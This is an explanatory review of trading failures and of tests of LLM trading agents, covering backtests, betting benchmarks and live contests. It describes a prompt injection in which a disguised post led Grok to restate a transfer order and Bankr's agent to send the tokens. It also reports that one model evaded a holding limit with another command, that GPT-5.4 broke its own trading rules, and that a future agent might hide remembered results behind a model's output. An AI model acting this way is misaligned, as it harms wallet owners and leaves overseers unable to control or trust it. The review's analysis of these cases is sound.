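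Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff generally did not read such messages. The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, less than a three-thousandth of the final positions, but no code stopped new orders when the account passed it. Knight relied on people to watch a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Another control capped how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but it did not cover these orders, which had arrived before the opening.

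Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected the system involved, but the SEC found that Knight did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

The unwanted trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%. The losses left Knight short of capital, and its parent company merged with the trading firm GETCO the following July. Knight also paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks. The failure came entirely from fixed code and operators' mistakes, not from a learned model. But even a model that made perfect trading decisions could have lost the money if it had sent its orders through Knight's software.

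### False news in 2000 and 2013

A fake press release about Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment, is the clearest early case of someone profiting from false information. In August 2000, Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old who was losing money on a bet against the company's shares, sent the release through a distribution service where he had recently worked. It falsely stated that the chief executive had resigned and that Emulex would restate its earnings. Financial news services repeated the story, and Emulex lost $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes, a figure Wang and Saxena also cite. Nasdaq halted trading, Emulex denied the story, and the shares regained most of their value the same day. Jakob made about $240,000 and later went to prison.

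People were mainly at fault here, including the journalists who relayed the release without calling the company. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level, probably deepened the fall. LLMs offer no obvious protection against the same trick. When Wang and Saxena showed the old release to three models, all three sold their entire position.

The second hoax briefly moved the whole US market. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within minutes, the Dow fell by about 1% and the companies in the S&P 500 index lost roughly $136 billion in value. Prices recovered almost as quickly once the AP and the White House denied the story. A hacker group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, apparently for political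 rather than financial reasons.

Many commentators blamed programs that scan news and trade on it without a person checking. The speed of the fall makes this plausible, but human traders can also sell within seconds, and simpler programs may have reacted only to the falling price. There seems to be no official reconstruction that separates these causes, so the AP tweet is weaker evidence about news-reading algorithms than people often assume.

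Both hoaxes came through channels that readers had good reason to trust. A system that checked only whether the source was reputable would probably have accepted either one. To detect the hoax, it would have had to wait for a second, independent source, and by then the price might have moved.

### AI agents with crypto wallets

The best-known losses by LLM agents involve cryptocurrency. A program can control a crypto wallet directly, with no broker to check its orders, and it generally can't reverse a payment after sending it.

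In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000, an account on the social network X, and permission to trade. Strangers created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. It began regularly sending small amounts of the token to people who asked for money. On 22 February, a stranger asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent all 52.4 million of its tokens.

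In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) explained that the agent gave away its tokens by mistake after its session crashed, not because of a hack or a prompt injection. The session had crashed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent picked up its habit of giving money away, but did not learn that it already owned millions of tokens. It bought about $300 worth of tokens for a stranger, checked its balance, assumed that the whole balance came from this purchase, and sent it all.

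An X user suggested instead that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misplaced the decimal point by three places (HodlFM, 2026). Pash's account seems more likely, because a decimal error would match the wallet's entire holding only by coincidence. Some users suspected a publicity stunt, but HodlFM found no confirmation.

The widely repeated figure of a $250,000 loss comes from the agent's own post. HodlFM put the tokens' market value at $441,788, and Pash at roughly $450,000. But SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the stranger sold them all within about 15 minutes for only about $40,000. The sale probably raised so little because there were too few buyers. The $40,000 is a better guide to what the agent could have raised by selling its tokens that day. The attention increased trading in the token, which earned the agent fees, and Pash reported that the wallet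 soon held more than $300,000.

The LLM drew the wrong conclusion from its balance, but ordinary software faults had removed the information it needed, and Pash had not limited how much it could send. A cap of $1,000 per transfer would have prevented the loss even with the same model.

In May 2026, an attacker stole 3 billion tokens from a crypto wallet linked to the X account of Grok, xAI's LLM. Bankr, a service that carries out crypto transactions in response to posts on X, had created the wallet automatically, as it did for every X account that interacted with it. The attacker posted a disguised payment instruction, which Grok restated in plain language in a public reply. Bankr's agent treated the reply as a genuine order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens to the attacker. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's statement that a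 prompt injection "got grok to issue a transfer instruction".

Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr's founder said 80% of the funds came back. A group representing the token's community said the attacker offered to return the money only after its members obtained the attacker's personal details. The transfer is visible on a public ledger, but the attacker's post is gone, so CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs it from other people's descriptions.

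Grok's reply would have been harmless if nobody had connected it to a wallet. The more serious fault was the design of Bankr's agent, which let text from another LLM authorise a payment. Bankr had known about this danger, and an earlier version of its agent ignored replies from Grok. Developers left out that safeguard when they rewrote the software, much as Knight disabled its own counter by moving it.

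*Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, by Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), cites another theft as evidence that attackers can steer trading agents. In March 2025, someone sent instructions to an agent called aixbt through its control panel, and it transferred about $106,000 in the cryptocurrency ether. But an intruder with access to a payment system's controls can often steal money whether or not the system contains an LLM. The Grok case is better evidence of a weakness specific to LLM agents, because the attacker manipulated the agents from outside, through text.

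### Limits of the public record

Trading firms have good reasons not to explain their losses, because doing so can reveal their strategy and alarm their investors. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions, could not tell whether the initial sale in August 2007 was forced or voluntary, and called their conclusions tentative. In their first paper, they assumed that some people in the industry knew what had happened. A year later, they thought that even those directly involved may not have understood the wider events.

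Knight's failure is unusually well documented because it was too large to hide and the SEC investigated it. The SEC's order also describes the $7.5 million loss from the previous year, which might have attracted little notice without the larger one. Other firms have probably had losses of that smaller size that never became public.

Crypto losses may be overrepresented among known failures of AI agents because anyone can look up a crypto transfer. Mistakes in ordinary brokerage accounts are much harder to spot. If an agent misreads an instruction and buys the wrong share, the account may show only an unprofitable trade. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reviewed the terms of five platforms that offer AI trading agents and found that all five place the risk of bad decisions on the customer.

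Prevented failures are the hardest to find, because when an agent ignores a false headline or a limit blocks an oversized order, usually nothing gets reported. Known incidents therefore can't show how often automated systems fail, or how many failures a particular safeguard has stopped.

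## Tests on historical market data

Researchers also test AI agents by letting them trade in replays of past markets. A replay for a fixed-rule algorithm needs little more than a table of old prices, but a replay for an LLM agent also has to recreate what the agent would have read before each decision.

The backtest in Wang (2026), *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, follows the usual steps. After every fifth trading day, software writes a prompt with recent returns for 56 large US stocks, up to three headlines about each, and the state of a simulated account that started with $100,000. The LLM replies with a list of orders. The software fills them at the next morning's opening prices, subtracts trading costs and updates the account.

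Researchers then ask how much of the account's return came from skill. The usual method splits the return into two parts, beta and alpha:

strategy's return − risk-free rate = α + β × (market's return − risk-free rate) + error

Beta measures how strongly a strategy's returns move with the market, and alpha is the average return that beta doesn't explain. Suppose the market returns 12% and government bills pay 4%. An account with half its money in an index fund and half in bills earns 8%, with a beta of 0.5 and an alpha of zero. An agent with the same beta that earns 10% has an alpha of 2%.

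### Information from the future

*Look-ahead bias* is an error in which a backtested system uses information that was not available at the time. An LLM agent can get this information from the news feed or from the model's memory.

Many backtests match headlines to prices by date. A headline from 4:05 pm then appears next to that day's 4 pm closing price, so the strategy can trade at a price from before the news came out. Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys after good company results or forecasts and sells short after bad ones. On data from 2026, the rule earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines by date and traded at closing prices. When the rule had to wait for publication and trade at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade. The difference came mostly from 178 headlines that companies and news services published after the close.

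The price at which an agent's orders are filled matters as much as the news it receives. When Wang gave LLM agents the evening's headlines early but still filled their orders the next morning, their returns did not improve, because the morning price already reflected the news.

The model's memory is harder to control, because an LLM trading in a replay of 2022 may have read about 2022 during training. Wang gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna no market data and asked how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods that year. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after the model's training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero.

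Hiding names and dates is a partial remedy. In Wang's "blind" runs, labels such as S01 replace stock names, numbers replace dates, and all prices start at 100. A model is then less likely to recognise the data, but it could still recognise the crash of early 2020 from the pattern of prices.

### Lucky winners and missing costs

Many published tests of LLM agents are very small. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the tests behind nine designs. TradingAgents was tested on three stocks over three months, and FinMem on five stocks over six months. Researchers also tend to pick famous companies such as Tesla and Amazon, which are famous partly because their shares did well. Picking stocks this way creates *survivorship bias*, which can be large. Wang's 56 stocks, chosen because they are large today, returned 40.1%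 in 2020 if held in equal amounts, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 17.2%.

A small test also makes it easy to mistake luck for skill. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of an agent on the same year of data, and none has any skill. In Wang's runs, which lasted about a year, the standard error of an agent's alpha was about 7.2% a year. Each version's measured alpha is therefore like a random draw from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 7.2%. The best of 20 independent draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner seems to have an alpha of about 13% a year. The probability that at least one version passes the usual test of statistical significance, with an alpha more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, is:

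1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

With 100 versions, the best alpha averages about 18%, and the probability rises to 92%. Versions of one agent often make similar trades, so the real effect is probably smaller. But if the team publishes only the best version, readers can't correct for this effect.

The same noise makes real skill hard to prove. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so an agent with a true alpha of 3% a year would need about 23 years of data before its alpha was twice the standard error.

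Tests that leave out trading costs overstate the returns of agents that trade often. In Wang's tests, each trade costs at least 0.05% of its value. At that rate, an agent that replaces its whole portfolio every week pays about 5% of the portfolio's value a year. Minimum fees can also hurt returns in small accounts. In tests by Li and colleagues, each order costs at least $0.99, so 100 orders would cost a $5,000 account about 2% of its value.

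### Retesting earlier agents over two decades

Li and colleagues built FINSABER, a testing framework, to see whether the reported success of LLM agents holds up in a longer and broader test. It covers 2004 to 2024 and more than 100 stocks, including companies that have since been delisted. They retested two agents whose code is public, FinMem and FinAgent, against simple rules, statistical forecasts and reinforcement-learning traders.

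A retest of the AI trading agent FinMem began with four stocks from the original tests and the same six months, October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's originally reported gain on Tesla was 61.8%. In the retest, it gained 19.9% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with the larger GPT-4o. Both results were far better than holding Tesla, which lost 20.5%. On Microsoft, FinMem lost 7.1% with the smaller model and gained 12.8% with the larger one, while holding the stock earned 21.2%.

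Over the full period, the agents still did best on Tesla. FinMem earned 42.2% a year and FinAgent 38.6%, compared with 37.8% for holding the stock. On Netflix, both agents earned less than the 23.9% a year from holding the stock.

The fairest comparison avoids hand-picking famous stocks. Li and colleagues repeatedly selected stocks from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time, using four methods, including random selection. On the randomly selected stocks, buying and holding earned 6.7% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.32. FinAgent earned 4.5%, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.09, and FinMem lost 0.1% a year.

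FinAgent did better with stocks that had recently risen, earning 13.95% a year compared with 9.9% from holding them. This was the highest return of any strategy in that test, but ARIMA, a standard statistical method that forecasts from past prices, earned 13.3% with much less risk. FinAgent's alpha was 6.6% a year with a p-value of 0.35, so an agent with no skill would have an alpha at least that far from zero about a third of the time. FinAgent may be good at following existing trends, but this result is too noisy to show that it is.

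To compare market regimes, Li and colleagues called a year rising if the S&P 500 gained at least 20% and falling if it lost at least 20%. The average Sharpe ratios were:

| Strategy | Rising years | Falling years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious when the market rose and too aggressive when it fell. By their own figures, FinAgent did worse than buy-and-hold in falling markets, although they write that it halved buy-and-hold's shortfall. The evidence on falling markets is limited because 2008 is the only calendar year in the period when the index clearly lost more than 20%.

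FINSABER does not remove the models' memory of the test period. Li and colleagues point out that this memory should help the agents, which makes their poor results more convincing. The models' age is a more serious limitation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the retest shows that the original claims were fragile but does not show that newer agents would fail the same way.

### Newer models in three markets

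Wang's results, published in November 2026, cover newer but mostly small or mid-size models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Six models traded through the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The average is stronger evidence than any single run, because one year is too short to detect modest skill.

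The agents did better in 2022 than FINSABER's results suggest. The S&P 500 fund lost 18.6% that year, while the models' average results in blind runs ranged from a loss of 8.4% to a gain of 1.4%. But they kept more than half their money in cash on an average day, which would have limited any investor's losses. Holding so much cash also reduced their gains in 2026, when the fund gained 12.1% and no model averaged more than 8.1%.

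In 2020, the agents changed their holdings at the wrong times. On average, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. A simple trend-following rule earned 67.4% that year, more than any of the agents.

Wang also tested whether the agents benefited from reading the news. All five models that traded more than a few times tended to buy stocks with positive headlines, but these headlines had almost no relation to returns over the following week. When two models traded again without headlines, their returns fell by an average of 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Giving them headlines about the wrong companies made no clear difference either.

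### A useful signal that did not help the trader

Even when an LLM extracts something useful from the news, a trading system may not profit from it. *When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026) tested this with a system that combined an LLM with a reinforcement-learning trader. Each day, the LLM read the news and company filings about a stock and turned them into numbers, such as how positive and how important the news was and whether sources conflicted. The trader received these numbers along with prices.

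Yang first searched for a good prompt. Claude proposed changes, and Yang kept the version whose sentiment scores best ranked stocks by their returns over the next five days. The trader then trained on 2023 and 2024 and faced two test periods. The first half of 2025 included a shock from US tariffs, and the second half was calmer. Yang ran each version of the trader five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events in training. The average Sharpe ratios were:

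| Information given to the trader | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prices only | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Prices and LLM signals | −0.41 | 1.00 |
| Prices and economic data | −0.01 | 1.10 |
| All three | −0.27 | 1.04 |

During the shock, the trader with LLM signals lost an average of 16.4%, compared with 5.0% for the one that used only prices. In the calmer period, the LLM signals seemed to help.

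A signal can correctly predict which stocks will do better and still lose a trader money, because the trader must also decide whether to hold stocks or cash. Suppose a signal correctly predicts that stock A will do better than stock B, and the trader puts 80% of its money in A and 20% in B. In a calm week, A rises 2% and B stays level, so the trader gains 1.6%. In a crisis, A falls 8% and B falls 10%. The ranking is still right, but the trader loses 8.4% and would have done better holding cash. Yang argues that economic data, such as expected market volatility and interest rates, can help a trader choose between stocks and cash, even though they don't show which stock will do best.

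The signal itself may also have stopped working. Yang writes in the summary that the signals were predictive on data not used to develop them, but the supporting figures come from 2023 and 2024. Data from those years was new to the prompt but not to the trader, and the LLM may have memorized it. The prompt had been tuned on data from January 2025, and when Yang tested it on data from February 2025, its sentiment scores ranked stocks slightly worse than chance. The experiment can't show whether the signal failed or the trader used a good signal badly.

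Chance could also explain the result. The Sharpe ratios varied widely between seeds, and no difference from the price-only trader in the shock period was statistically significant. The study therefore illustrates how a valid signal can fail, but it does not prove that LLM signals do harm in a crisis.

### A season of football betting

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions under uncertainty by having LLM agents bet on a replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Before each day of matches, an agent saw the fixtures and bookmakers' odds, wrote code to predict the results, and placed bets. It then received the results and new player statistics. A season took 500 to 1,000 tool calls.

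In the results from April 2026, all five models in the main comparison lost money on average over five runs:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor with no special knowledge would lose about 5% of the money staked. But agents could avoid nearly all of this loss, because the rules required only one bet per day of matches and allowed it to be a penny. In one GPT-5.4 run, the agent switched to penny bets after working out that it had no advantage over the market.

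Newly promoted teams created a clear distribution shift. Luton Town had not played in the top division since 1992, so the agents' Premier League data included none of its matches. In 22 of 25 runs, the agent had no general method for promoted teams. One GLM-5 agent identified its apparent advantage in Luton's matches as an error and stopped betting on them, but kept betting on the other two promoted teams.

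Agents also failed to carry out their own plans. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for calculating stakes, never managed to use it, and accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on one match. Runs in which agents kept updating their prediction models lost 11.1% on average, while runs with no adaptation lost 70.0%. But the stronger models adapted more often, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

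A person with two years' experience building football models made a 5.1% profit with the same data, but from only 39 bets, and by that person's own estimates the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with expert guidance than on its own. When three runs received the checklist that experts had used to grade strategies, their average loss fell to 0.7%.

Football betting can stand in for some parts of trading because an agent has to find prices that are wrong, decide how much to risk, and notice when old patterns stop working. The results are unambiguous, and it is easier to reconstruct what a bettor could have known before a match than everything an investor could have read. But a bet doesn't affect who wins the match in the way that a large share sale can affect the share price. The benchmark also leaves out fake news and agents all selling the same asset at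 once. Unskilled bettors should expect to lose, even though unskilled investors can profit when the stock market rises.

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published KellyBench scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The closest recent evidence is *JockeyBench* (October 2026), a horse-racing benchmark that includes the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It tested 29 combinations of model and method by placing an equal bet on each one's top choice in 324 races, and all 29 lost money on average. In a related comparison of 20 models, bets on which horse would win lost 21.3% of the money staked. Japanese betting pools typically keep about 20% of such bets, so this is close to what bettors with no advantage would lose. JockeyBench is harsher than KellyBench in one way, because a model can't protect its money by making tiny bets.

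### Evidence in favour of the agents

Some backtests have more encouraging results. In *StockBench*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) let 13 models trade 20 large US stocks from March to June 2025, after the training cut-off of most leading models at the time. Buying equal amounts of all 20 stocks and holding them returned 0.4%. Eight models returned more, up to 2.5%, and all 13 had smaller drawdowns than buy-and-hold. The researchers nevertheless write in their summary that most models struggled to beat buy-and-hold.

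These gains may not be large enough to matter. The test covered only 82 trading days and left out trading costs. If trading had cost 0.05% of the amount traded, an agent that traded half the value of its account each day would have paid about 2% of its account over the period, roughly the best model's advantage. The number of stocks also affected the results. Kimi K2 lost 4.6% with five stocks, gained 3.2% with ten and 1.9% with 20, and lost 0.5% with 30.

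Forecasts of real-world events provide stronger evidence that models can make useful predictions. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) used 94,453 forecasts by 18 leading models on events from Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Simple betting rules did not consistently make money from these forecasts, but a rule based on the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts, reliably did for the stronger models. So a model's forecasts can contain information that market prices don't reflect, and the model can still lose money if it chooses the wrong bet sizes.

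LLM agents can also follow risk instructions well. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain or dangerous markets, its average share in stocks was 30.3 percentage points lower and its maximum drawdown was 9.4 points smaller. It held less in stocks in all six pairs of runs. This could make the agent useful to someone who already has a strategy, but it doesn't show that the agent can find good investments.

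### How to make backtests more trustworthy

Testing only on data from after the training cut-off, as StockBench does, is the simplest way to guard against a model having memorised the test data. But such periods are short, and each new model needs a new period. If Wang's estimate of noise also applied to StockBench's 82 days, the standard error of an agent's alpha would be nearly 13% a year. Tests on older data can be longer and cover more market regimes, but the model may have memorised the data. Researchers can test on both kinds of data and report the results separately.

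Repeated runs show how much of a result is luck. Chen and colleagues ran each StockBench agent three times and reported the average. In Wang's tests, two runs that differed only in their random seed ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart. The gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points, so a ranking based on one run per model would be unreliable. But repeated runs can't remove the luck that comes from testing every agent in the same few months.

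*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of LLM trading research, recommends that researchers run a final test on data they kept sealed while developing the agent, and that they report trading costs, logs and how orders were filled. Researchers should also disclose how many versions they tried, because readers need that number to judge the best version's results. Wang adds that they should separate alpha from market exposure and compare each trade with a random stock from the same industry on the same day, a test in which Wang's agents did no better than chance.

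Other researchers should be able to check a backtest for leaks of future information. Wang's method replaces all prices and headlines after a cutoff day with random ones and replays the model's recorded answers. If anything the agent saw up to the cutoff changes, the test has a leak. With cutoffs on days when the agent made a decision, the method caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted. It missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data when the cutoffs were at fixed points in the test.

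Even a backtest that passes all these checks is weak evidence about real trading. Ye, Han and colleagues make this argument in *The Alpha Illusion* (2026), saying that reported alpha from LLM agents should not count as evidence that the agents are ready for use. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of backtesting practices, cites their paper.

Memory of past results may also become a harder problem as models improve. During one KellyBench run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it remembered Manchester City's 3–0 win at Burnley, but it followed its statistical model instead. A future agent could bet on a result it remembers and present the bet as its statistical model's recommendation. Grady and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they plan to move to live matches once models start to do well.

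## Trials with live markets

In a live trial, an AI agent trades on prices as they arrive, so the model can't have read about the outcome during training. *Time Travel is Cheating* (2025) argues for live trials for this reason and introduces one called DeepFund.

The drawback of a live trial is that it covers one short stretch of market history, which nobody can run again. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) argues that one run per model is not enough in live trials, and the same is true of backtests.

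A live trial doesn't always involve real money. In *paper trading*, an agent sees live prices but trades in a simulated account. Its orders don't move the market, and they may go through at prices that no real buyer or seller would have accepted.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known trial with real money is Alpha Arena, which the startup Nof1 launched in October 2025. In the first season, six models each traded $10,000 for 17 days on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. They used perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price rising or falling with leverage. Leverage means the position is larger than the money put up. At the maximum leverage of 20, a trader who puts up $500 holds a $10,000 position and loses the $500 if the price moves 5% in the wrong direction.

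In the trial described in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, software sent each model the same instructions, recent market data for six cryptocurrencies, and the state of its account every two to three minutes. The models received no news. Each replied with any trade to make, the leverage, a confidence score, and an exit plan that set one price for taking a profit and another for cutting a loss.

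One trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how much leverage mattered. On 19 October, when the model's account held about $10,300, it bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with 20x leverage. The position was worth about $67,000, more than six times the account. Over the next 16 hours, the model reviewed the position 443 times and kept it each time, until the price reached its target of $111,000. The 2.8% rise in bitcoin added about 18% to the account. If the price had fallen 1.5%, where the model planned to cut its loss, the account would have shrunk by about 10%.

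Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the final returns:

| Model | Return |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

Together, the six models lost 28% of their money. Only 25% to 30% of each model's trades made a profit, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

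Fees caused part of the losses. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, nearly a quarter of what it lost. Qwen paid more, $1,654, on only 43 trades, because fees depend on the size of a position and Qwen's were large. In test runs before the contest, fees had dominated the results as models took quick, tiny profits. Nof1 responded by requiring exit plans, encouraging fewer and larger trades, and introducing leverage. This probably reduced overtrading, but it also increased the loss on each bad trade.

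The models behaved very differently with the same prompt. Claude rarely bet that prices would fall, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did. Qwen usually reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but their confidence seemed unrelated to their results.

Small changes to the prompt also affected the models' behavior. When an early version listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though the prompt explained the order. Using "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing made some models indecisive. In another test, Nof1 limited Gemini 2.5 Flash to holding its positions three times in a row. The model used a different command to get around the limit, then went back to holding.

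### The stock contests

From 20 November, Nof1 ran four more contests at once, each lasting about two weeks. Eight models started each contest with $10,000 and traded tokens that track US technology shares. ForkLog reported at the launch that the first contest gave the models news and a memory, the second told them to preserve their capital, the third showed them their rivals' results, and the fourth required high leverage in every trade.

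The combined portfolio lost about a third of its value, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor. The best model, Grok 4.20, gained 34.6% in the contest that showed rivals' results and 12.1% across all four contests, so it averaged a gain of about 4.6% in the other three. It made 158 trades in its best contest, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt.

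The 32 results are weaker evidence than 32 separate trials would be, because all the models traded the same few assets in the same two weeks. Sina also points out that neither season included a buy-and-hold account for comparison.

### Luck in a two-week contest

On 27 October, a week before the first season ended, Qwen and DeepSeek had both roughly doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) tested whether this required skill by simulating random trades in the same coins, with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model.

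Even this makes the leading model look more impressive than it was, because it was the best of six. If six independent random traders compete, the probability that at least one does this well is:

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

The models often held similar positions, so the true figure is probably lower. Most of the gains had disappeared by the end, and Ross concluded that none of the models had done better than random trading.

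Short contests are also bad at identifying traders who do have skill. If a trader has a Sharpe ratio of S and the contest lasts T years, the expected return above the risk-free rate, measured in standard deviations, is roughly:

S × √T

For 17 days, √T is about 0.22. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 2, which would be excellent over a long period, would therefore have an expected result only 0.43 standard deviations above zero and would fall short of the risk-free rate in about a third of contests. Against five unskilled traders who take the same amount of risk, the skilled trader would finish first about 27% of the time, compared with 17% for a trader picked at random. The contest would have to last a year for the expected result to reach two standard deviations above zero, or four years if the trader's Sharpe ratio were 1.

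Leverage multiplies gains and noise equally, so it makes the differences between models look more decisive without solving this problem. Even with swings as small as those in Wang's stock backtests, the standard error of an agent's alpha in a two-week contest would be about 36% a year.

A contest can reveal more about a model's behaviour than about its skill, because a habit such as overtrading can show up clearly over many decisions even when the model's final rank is mostly luck. Each model in the first season made roughly 10,000 decisions.

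Results from many contests are more informative than any single ranking. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading arenas, and ThinkAdvisor reports that each had at least one profitable model. This is likely by luck alone when several models compete. But the median model made money in only two arenas, which suggests that trading costs and bad decisions usually outweigh any skill.

Public contests may understate what the best agents can do. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same agents would do better inside a hedge fund with its own research and better execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that people whose agents start to work will keep quiet about it.

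### Agent design and choice of model

Agent Market Arena tested whether the design of an agent matters more than the LLM inside it. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, combined four agent designs with five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. From 1 August to 30 September 2025, each of the 20 combinations made one paper-trading decision a day on each of two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. The results were:

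| Asset | Return from holding it | Combinations that did better |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tesla | +46.9% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | 16 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Ether | +18.6% | 5 of 20 |

Only 23 of the 80 results from Qian and colleagues support their conclusion that LLM agents consistently outperform buy-and-hold strategies. The study's formula for returns also leaves out trading costs. The agents' best results relative to buy-and-hold came on BioMarin, the only asset whose price fell.

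Their conclusion that an agent's design matters more than its model has better support. Average returns on Tesla ranged from −29% to +25% across designs, but only from −10% to +3% across models. The model still mattered a lot within some designs. TradeAgent, a team of analysts, researchers and a trader, lost 38.7% on Tesla with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Another design, HedgeFundAgent, had exactly the same return on each asset whichever of the five models it used. Qian and colleagues treat this as a sign of robustness, but it may mean that the LLM had no influence on the trades. Each combination ran only once, so a design that happened to bet the right way on Tesla would look better than it was.

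In April 2026, the University of Hong Kong began testing ten models with the same tools and leverage settings. Each started with $100,000 and traded major currencies, a US share index and precious metals at live prices. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports that returns after six weeks ranged from +9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek. Kimi and Seed also made money, while GPT and GLM roughly broke even. Three models made more than 1,000 trades each, but neither trading more nor taking more risk reliably improved returns.

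The trial had only one agent per model, so it is unclear how much of the 25-point gap came from the choice of model and how much from luck. The university also found that the results did not fully match its earlier rankings of the models' reasoning ability.

DeepSeek V3.2 did much better in another trial at about the same time. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had five models paper-trade US stocks and cryptocurrencies for 30 days from 13 April. When their instructions included written trading rules, DeepSeek gained 5.8% and GPT-5.4 gained 5.7%. The two trials covered different assets, so DeepSeek's better result doesn't prove that the rules helped, but it does show that one result is weak evidence of how well a model trades. The ranking also changed during the trial, with pairs of models swapping places 19 to 29 times, depending on the agent design.

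GPT-5.4 made a profit but passed only 68% of the checks on its hard trading rules, so an investor who looked only at the return would have missed that it often broke them.

### Larger and newer trials

The largest record of live trading comes from the DX Research Group, which built two trading platforms. On the first, 3,505 customers funded agents that traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies ("memecoins") with real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16.2% of these accounts finished with a profit. Fees of 2.3% per trade made it unusually hard to profit in this market. All the agents ran on the same model, and 1,544 of them once bought the same token within an hour.

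The second platform ran from June 2026 and hosted more than 500 agents, most with paper accounts and many using the newer Qwen3.7-Plus. By late July, they had lost $217,000. They would still have lost $148,000 without fees, so overtrading can't fully explain the losses. In one week in August, 15% of active agents made money, compared with 53% of human customers on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may have favoured better traders, but the simulated accounts left out some costs, so the agents' real results would probably have been worse.

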